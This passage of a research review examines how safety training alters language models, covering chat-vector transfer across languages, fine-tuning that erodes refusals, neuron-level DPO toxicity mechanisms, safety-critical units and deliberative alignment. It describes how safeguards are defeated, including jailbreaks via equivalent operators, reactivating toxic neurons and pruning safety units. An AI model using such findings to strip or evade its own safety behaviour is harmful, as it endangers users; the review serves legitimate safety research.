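| Chinese text, plus chat vector | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Chinese text and instructions, plus chat vector | 7.5% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Chat model, then Chinese text and instructions | 13.0% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% |

The chat vector made the Chinese model much safer without any safety training in Chinese. To see what this implies, let s(θ) be a model's safety score, u the language update and v the chat update. For small updates, a second-order approximation gives

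s(θ + u + v) ≈ s(θ) + g · (u + v) + ½ uᵀHu + ½ vᵀHv + uᵀHv

where g and H contain the first and second derivatives of the score. Only the last term depends on both updates, and they interfere little when it is close to zero. This can happen when the updates alter unrelated parts of the computation, even if both have high rank and change many weights.

Successful addition is therefore weak evidence that either update is shallow. A refusal circuit that chat training had built from scratch could also work in the Chinese model if that model still supplied the circuit's inputs in a similar form. The result is stronger evidence about language adaptation, because it suggests that training on billions of tokens of Chinese left many of the base model's representations usable. That supports premise 1, though Huang and colleagues did not trace any circuits.

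The updates did interfere with the language of the answers. The Chinese model with the chat vector answered only 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and another Chinese model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, answered 20.9%. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore come from switching to English, where the chat training is more effective. Halving the vector raised Chinese-LLaMA's share of Chinese answers to 99.9%, but it also raised the rate of unsafe responses to prompts about insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. Combining the half-strength vector with Chinese instruction tuning avoided both problems.

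The method has also been less reliable with newer models. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic and Burmese. The researchers expanded each model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings, the output layer, and the first and last two layers. The chat vector improved scores on two tests of toxic and hateful text, but Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 11 points lower than the unadapted chat model's. The chat vector and the language update can evidently interfere with each other even when language adaptation leaves most layers unchanged.

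### What later training does to existing safety behaviour

Huang and colleagues also reversed the order by training Llama 2's chat version on the Chinese text. On toxic Chinese prompts, its continuations had an average toxicity of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the adapted base model and 0.07 for the adapted base model with the chat vector added. The chat model kept some of the effect of its earlier training, but adding the chat vector after language adaptation preserved more of it.

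When Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted chat models directly, scores on the two toxicity tests improved in the new languages. Those tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to benign and harmful sentences and do not test refusal, so the improvement could come from better language ability. Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 14 points, and both models got worse at following English instructions.

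Yamaguchi and colleagues recovered part of the lost chat ability without more training. They averaged the adapted model's layers with the original's, then restored the original weights for the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Together these steps raised scores on an English instruction-following test by 13 to 14 points. In Llama, skipping the token restoration reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 58% to 37%. Language adaptation had apparently damaged the signals that activate chat behaviour, and may also have damaged the behaviour itself. The same could be true of refusal, but their tests don't show it.

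Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured harmful answers more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English, or on code or mathematics. All five datasets made the model less safe. Across these datasets and three safety tests, it gave harmful answers an average of 18.6% of the time after LoRA training and 9.2% after training all its weights. LoRA changes far fewer parameters, so this result also does not fit premise 3, although the two methods may also have differed in other training settings.

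The researchers then made a "safety vector" by training the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracting the resulting weights from the originals. Adding half of this vector reduced harmful answers to 5.1% after LoRA and 1.5% after full training. Within each training method, they used the same vector for every kind of data, which suggests that different tasks had weakened safety in related ways. But the vector reverses a harmful fine-tuning run, so it doesn't necessarily resemble the update from Meta's safety training.

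Fine-tuning on a new language is only one way to weaken a model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar losses in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes experiments in which harmless data in new or even invented languages also weakened safety. To show that the new language itself causes the loss, researchers would need to compare training on it with the same amount of training on a familiar language.

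### Safety features tied to a language

The transfer results suggest that safety training can act on representations common to many languages, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found in *When Safety Speaks a Language* that safety and language are often hard to separate. They applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in eight languages. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer as combinations of a few learned features, each with its own direction.

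For each language, they selected the five features that best predicted harmful responses, five for harmless responses, and five for the prompt's language. The safety features were most informative in the late layers. In those layers, the cosine similarity between a harm feature's direction and that of its closest language feature averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma, the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.13. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05.

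This overlap affected the models' output. When the researchers disabled the main harm features for Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also wrote substantially less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma mostly continued in Hindi. When the researchers replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, Llama continued in Vietnamese, but the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The two languages' safety features were almost unrelated in Llama (similarity 0.03) but very similar in Qwen (0.81).

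In the late layers of all three models, English safety features were the least similar to those of other languages. This may be compatible with the success of English refusal directions, because the two methods examined different parts of the computation. In Llama, refusal directions from different languages matched best around layer 12 of 32, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that languages shared safety features most in the middle layers. A model could compute part of the decision to refuse in a form shared across languages, then express it through later, more language-specific components. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen, where sharing was highest in the late layers.

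The measure is also coarse, because it uses only five features of each kind and the researchers intervened at one layer at a time. The overlap between safety and language is evidence against treating refusal as a language-independent module, but the researchers did not study base models, so the overlap could have formed during either pretraining or safety training.

### Missing links and poor understanding

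When a model answers harmful requests in a poorly covered language, it may not understand what they mean, which would be mainly a problem with its knowledge of the language. Alternatively, it may understand them, but that understanding may not be connected to its usual refusal mechanism, which would be a problem with how far safety training reaches.

Several findings favour the explanation that safety training fails to transfer to some languages because models understand those languages poorly. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that many studies treat limited pretraining coverage as the main obstacle to safety transfer. Models also follow ordinary instructions less reliably in poorly covered languages. Wang and colleagues attribute many failures to representations that do not clearly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ivanova found the same pattern in Qwen, which separated the two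 groups best in English, less well in Belarusian, and poorly in Bashkir and Tajik.

But poor separation does not reliably predict unsafe behaviour. On the measure Wang and colleagues used, where higher scores mean clearer groups, Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet it complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba than in German, where the rate was 3.5%. They argue that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group without being well separated from the harmless ones, so this score alone cannot show how safely the model will behave.

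Ivanova's intervention added the refusal direction by hand, which bypasses the need to recognise harm. If recognition were the only problem, this should have restored refusal almost completely, as it did in Belarusian. But the model still complied with more than 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so the connection from the refusal direction to an actual refusal may also be weaker in these two languages. However, the added direction came from layer 30, while the Bashkir signal best matched the English one around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. The remaining failures could therefore come from adding the signal in the wrong place.

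In another experiment described in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, researchers took layers important for safety from a model aligned in a well-covered language and put them into a model specialised in a poorly covered one. Safety improved, and performance on general tests stayed about the same. The second model could already use the language, so poor understanding is unlikely to explain all of its safety problems.

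Both problems probably contribute, and their relative importance should change as a model learns the language. Poor understanding is the more likely explanation for a model that has seen almost no Basque. If a model still failed to refuse after training on billions of Basque tokens, that would be better evidence of a missing link.

Llama 2 7B allows a direct test because Meta also released a chat version of it. Researchers could add its chat vector to the Basque model and ask the combined model, in Basque, to classify requests as harmful or harmless. They could then count refusals only among the harmful requests it classified correctly. If it complied with those requests, understanding a request would not be enough to trigger refusal.

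Researchers could repeat the test with the version trained on Basque alone, whose weights moved much further from the base model's. If the chat vector relies on representations inherited from the base model, it should work less well on that version.

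## Testing safety-tuned models directly

Safety-tuned models can be tested directly, without an analogy to language adaptation. Limited further training can weaken refusals in many of these models, but this fragility, like fast relearning, is not enough to identify the mechanism. It is more informative to compare a model's weights and activations before and after safety training, or to add part of the change to a model without safety training and measure how much safer it becomes.

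### An update that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a toy version of safety training in which they controlled everything the model learned. Whether a request is harmful often depends on both the action and its object. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. In their artificial data, the object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a grammar, and the action is a pair of operators. Each operator replaces every symbol with another by a fixed rule, and the model has to write out the result. For strings from one part of the grammar, eight of the ten operators used in safety training are safe and two are unsafe. This is reversed for strings from the other part, so the model has to consider the operator and the string together.

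The researchers first taught transformers with about 3 million parameters to apply the operators. They then trained the models to answer unsafe combinations with a "null" symbol, which stands for a refusal. They did this with SFT, DPO, and a form of unlearning that raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers the probability of the other.

To see what this training changed, they took the first weight matrix in a feed-forward layer and subtracted its old values from its new ones. The resulting update, ΔW, can be written as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ and writes to one output direction uᵢ, with strength sᵢ. For an incoming activation a,

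ΔW a = Σᵢ sᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

The input directions span the row space of the update. Jain and colleagues scaled all activations to the same length, then projected them onto these directions to measure how strongly each input triggered each part of the update. In the last layers, unsafe inputs strongly triggered a few parts, while safe inputs triggered almost none. The contrast was clearer with DPO than with SFT.

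In these small models, a few directions accounted for most of the effect of safety training under all three methods, so the training was shallow in roughly the low-rank sense. But the output directions of ΔW lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the old matrix could produce. The layer therefore computed something new for unsafe inputs, which is not rerouting in the strict sense.

Some of that would happen by chance. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside that span. The better evidence is that updates from safety training lay further outside it than an update from ordinary instruction training. The toy models had not been trained earlier to produce the null symbol, whereas Llama 2's base model could already complete a refusal. The experiment may therefore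 exaggerate how much safety training has to add to a real model.

#### Moving along the update

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the update caused the change in behaviour, by adding different amounts of it to the old weights:

W(α) = W_before + α ΔW

The model has no safety training at α = 0 and all of it at α = 1. Values in between are interpolation, and values above 1 are extrapolation. As α rose, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved steadily apart. Extrapolation made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of performance on safe inputs. It did not have this benefit with DPO or unlearning.

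So SFT had changed the model in a useful direction, but not far enough. We can't tell from this whether the update rerouted old circuits or built a new detector, because scaling up either change could strengthen refusal.

#### Requests that avoid the update

Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, and barely triggered the update. In one attack, the researchers used two operators left out of safety training. Each did the same thing as an operator included in that training, much as a word in another language can mean the same as an English one. At the higher of two learning rates, the models followed these requests 100% of the time after SFT, 96.1% after DPO and 98.5% after unlearning. They had learned to refuse particular operators rather than what those operators did. The transfer of English safety training to other languages shows that larger models share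 more between languages than these models did between equivalent operators.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe activations in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But Meta had not released versions with only instruction training, so they compared the chat models with the base models. The differences they measured therefore include everything Meta taught these models after pretraining, not just safety.

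### How DPO reduces toxicity

When DPO made the multilingual model mGPT less toxic, it reduced the activity of neurons that promote toxic words. It was unclear whether the neurons themselves had changed or only their inputs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had answered this question for GPT-2 Medium, an English model with 355 million parameters.

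"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" uses a toxicity probe to find 128 neurons in GPT-2 medium that promote toxic words. It then trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which reduces the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' weights hardly change, but the neurons become less active because they receive different inputs from earlier layers.

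Tiny changes in many earlier neurons produced this shift. In GPT-2, a neuron that is inactive on a given input usually has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. DPO moved the output weights of many such neurons in the direction opposite to the shift, and multiplying by the negative activation reversed the sign. For example, if a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes an output weight by −0.001, the neuron's contribution rises by 0.0001. Thousands of these contributions can together move a later neuron's input enough to keep that neuron inactive.

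Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. DPO had not removed the model's ability to write toxic text, so the training was shallow in that sense.

#### Most of the effect lies elsewhere

Reactivating a few neurons can restore toxicity even if quieting them was not the main way DPO reduced it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, the lead author of the first study, tested in four models whether quieting was the main mechanism. For each model, they took the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe and, in the version without DPO, set their activations to the average values they had after DPO. If quieting these neurons explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen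 nearly as far as it did with DPO.

Toxicity fell by only 23.9% as much in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. With a smaller set of neurons, chosen because they promoted recognisably toxic words, the figures ranged from 0.4% to 19.7%. The original account therefore explains less than a quarter of the effect even in the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed it, and very little in two of the larger ones.

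To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron wrote along the toxicity direction t before and after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢ_before vᵢ_before − mᵢ_after vᵢ_after) · t / ‖t‖

Here mᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its vector of output weights. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO (positive Δᵢ), and the others contributed more. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their output weights pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. They then set the neurons in these groups to their post-DPO activations, adding one group at a time.

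| Change to the untrained model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Plus away from toxicity, negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Plus towards toxicity, negative activation | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
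| Plus away from toxicity, positive activation | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| For comparison, the DPO model | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Together, the four groups came close to the effect of DPO or exceeded it. This isn't very surprising, because by definition they include every neuron that contributed less toxicity after DPO, about 239,000 in Llama. They could exceed DPO because they exclude the neurons that contributed more toxicity after it. The groups are a way of sorting a change that is spread over the whole network, and we shouldn't read them as four separate mechanisms.

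The evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons is much stronger. Yang and colleagues also adjusted the activations of 55% of neurons by only 1% each, in the direction that reduced toxicity. Without any training, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, though they continued ordinary text somewhat less closely.

The dispute matters for how we use the word "shallow". In these four models, DPO was shallow in that it changed individual weights very little, and Yang and colleagues still describe the harmful ability as thinly masked. But it did not work by switching off a small toxic circuit. The result also leaves open whether the spread-out change counts as rerouting, because each neuron kept nearly the same output weights while the small changes together sent a new signal to later layers.

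Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes because it penalises moving away from the reference model. In the earlier letter-counting experiments, which used no such penalty, fine-tuning added local wrappers. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the penalty alone, and the two studies also used very different models and tasks.

### How much safety the output layer can supply

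Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of a chat model's behaviour they could reproduce without changing any of the base model's internal layers. A language model's last weight matrix turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything else and trained an adjustment to that matrix:

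scores = (W_base + ΔW) · h_base(x)

Here h_base(x) is the final activation that the untouched layers produce for the text x. Chen and colleagues trained the adjustment to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of its chat version. They used this method, called distillation, so that the adjustment would learn only from the chat model and not from new answers. They call what it can learn "superficial knowledge", because the adjustment can change which token the model picks but not how the layers combine information from earlier text.

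| Model | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Correct answers, GSM8K | True and informative answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| With new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B: base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| With new output layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Chat version | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B: base | 92% | 22.4% | 33% |
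| With new output layer | 12% | 27.7% | 64% |
| Chat version | 6% | 44.0% | 75% |

The adjustment also reduced toxicity scores to zero in all three models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it again removed all toxic and harmful answers but recovered only part of the gain in mathematics and truthfulness.

Safety needed so little because the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. A model that starts with a refusal tends to continue it. The output layer produces the opening from the base model's final activations, so the result suggests that those activations already carry the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from others.

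Mathematics shows the limits of the method. On one problem, the adjusted Llama model copied the chat model's step-by-step style and multiplied correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. An output layer can make "To find the total" a likely opening, but it can't improve how the layers below it add. The gap on truthfulness is less consistent, at only two questions out of 100 for Llama 2 7B but 16 for the 13B model.

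The safety test consisted of 100 harmful prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts, so a model that refused far too often could still get a perfect score. The adjusted models still answered mathematics questions, so they were not refusing everything, but the study did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

In these models, safety was shallow in the sense that it mostly affected the first few tokens, and changing one matrix was enough to reproduce it on simple requests. This doesn't show that Meta's training worked the same way. Chat training could change every layer, and distillation can compress a complicated mechanism into a simpler one that gives the same answers on the test.

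### A small set of safety-critical units

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) proposes that a model able to carry out harmful requests already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it whether to comply or refuse and give it a simple way of refusing. If the decision is that simple, a small part of the network should be able to make it.

To look for that part, they scored each neuron or channel by how much its activation varied across a set of prompts, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They did this once with prompts that test safety and once with prompts that test general ability, which they call utility. The two scores gave four types of unit:

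- safety-critical units, which matter mainly for safety;
- utility-critical units, which matter mainly for general ability;
- complex units, which contribute to both;
- redundant units, which contribute little to either.

They then removed each of the other types of unit, kept the complex units, and tested the models without a system prompt. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, followed by average accuracy on general tests.

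| Units removed | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% / 58.3% | 29% / 61.2% |
| Safety-critical (1.3% and 1.4% of units) | 84% / 56.9% | 93% / 57.6% |
| Utility-critical (13.3% and 6.8%) | 48% / 42.7% | 24% / 44.4% |
| Redundant (14.8% and 6.6%) | 19% / 55.5% | 24% / 60.8% |

Removing just over 1% of the units disabled most of the safety behaviour but had little effect on general ability. Nguyen and colleagues summarise other research that reports even greater concentration, down to a single neuron. But a behaviour can depend on a few units without being contained in them. Most of the remaining units, about 71% of the Llama 2 model and 85% of the Llama 3 model, were complex, and Li and Kim write that safety relies on the critical units but is not constructed by them. Ulurmak and Kurban also accept that some refusal may be modular, but they do not conclude that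 safety as a whole is an added filter.

#### Freezing the units

If these units contained the safety behaviour, keeping their weights fixed during later training should preserve it. Li and Kim fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

| Model and later training | Before | Normal fine-tuning | Safety-critical units and 6% of complex units frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
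|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Freezing reduced the loss but did not prevent it, especially in Llama 3. The DPO experiments suggest this is because a neuron with unchanged weights can still behave differently when its inputs from other parts of the network change. Safety in these models therefore seems to depend on how the critical units work with the rest of the network.

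Li and Kim also compared the types of unit in Llama 2 7B before and after Meta's chat training. Afterward, many units that had supported general ability also supported safety, or supported safety alone, while most redundant units stayed unused. This is some of the most direct evidence for reuse, because the training used units that were already active. It isn't evidence for strict rerouting, since a unit that takes on a new role may also compute something new. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing for strict rerouting by restricting safety training to neurons they had selected before that training began.

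#### More than a choice between refusing and complying

An experiment in *ShallowDefend* bears on the idea that safety training mainly teaches a binary choice. The paper's models write a short assessment of a request, end it with a decision to refuse or comply, and then reply. The researchers replaced the assessment with a standard text ending in the decision they wanted.

When the text ended in a decision to refuse, even models without safety training gave perfectly safe replies. This fits Li and Kim's hypothesis, because the models didn't need to learn anything new to carry out a refusal. When the text ended in a decision to comply, models without safety training became much less safe, but those with it remained far safer. If the training had only taught models which decision to make, both groups should have become equally unsafe, so it had also changed how they wrote the reply. The result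 held for both model families tested, though only with this training method.

### Does reasoning make safety training deeper?

Hu and colleagues tested whether ordinary refusals depend on a model's ability to reason. They disabled neurons critical for reasoning and then trained probes on the remaining activations. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on a reasoning task but hardly changed on a safety task. Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety training relies on shortcuts. But the probes already scored nearly 100% on the safety task at every layer when all the neurons were intact. On a task that easy, their accuracy might stay high after almost any damage to the model. Probe accuracy also does not measure whether the model would still refuse.

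Deliberative alignment is meant to make safety depend on reasoning. A strong reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train another model, the student, on the reasoning and answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies this method to six student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using SFT with LoRA and later reinforcement learning.

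They call the result deep because the students were harder to jailbreak. When another language model repeatedly reworded harmful requests, its success rate fell from 88% to 68% against Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and from 68% to 18% against Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. "Deep" here describes the models' behaviour. The researchers didn't trace the models' circuits, so the improvement could have come from new mechanisms or from better use of old ones.

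Some unsafe behaviour remained, and the students often gave both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang ran each response through the student and through the same model before this training, then measured the cosine similarity of the two models' activations at the last token. The activations were more similar for unsafe responses than for safe ones. When they sampled eight responses and kept the one with the lowest similarity, the success rate of harmful requests fell by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22% to 48%. The same procedure had little effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning.

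These results suggest that the training was shallow in the sense that the old behaviour survived alongside the new one. They do not show that unsafe responses came from old circuits. A long, reasoned refusal is unlike anything the starting model usually writes, so the two models may process it differently just because of its style. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned, probably with some safety training, so the unsafe behaviour that survived can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

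### The missing experiment

Direct tests can tell us what safety training did to particular models, but not whether language adaptation would have done the same under equal conditions. To find out, researchers would have to start both kinds of training from one base model and match the number of tokens, the learning rate and the objective. Llama 2 7B is a good candidate because it knows little Basque and its base version has had no safety fine-tuning. Each objective can have a language version and a safety version:

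| Objective | Language version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Basque documents | Documents about safety rules and how to apply them |
| SFT | Instructions with responses in Basque | Harmful and harmless requests with suitable responses |
| DPO | An answer in Basque preferred to the same answer in English | A refusal preferred to a harmful answer |

All six runs could use 4 million tokens, the estimated size of the 20,000-example safety dataset. Repeating the two next-token runs with 200 million tokens, about as many as Qwen3's safety mid-training used, would show the effect of data volume. The number of steps, optimiser, numerical precision and share of replay should also be the same within each comparison, and each run should be repeated with several random seeds.

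Datasets with the same number of tokens will still differ in other ways. Llama 2 probably splits Basque words into more tokens than English ones, so the Basque dataset would contain less text. The model will also predict Basque much worse at first. Researchers should record the initial loss for each dataset instead of trying to remove this difference, because it is part of what makes a task new.

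Researchers would then apply the circuit measures proposed earlier to every model. They would compare any circuit overlap with the overlap among repeated extractions from one unchanged model. They would also test whether the new behaviour persists after they restore the circuit's old weights.

If data volume determines how deeply training changes a model, the Basque and safety runs should look alike at 4 million tokens, and both should change the model more deeply at 200 million. If the objective matters most, the two DPO runs should resemble each other more than either resembles the SFT run on the same subject. If novelty matters most, the Basque and safety runs should differ even with the same objective and number of tokens, and the behaviour the base model already partly had should survive better when the base model's weights are restored.
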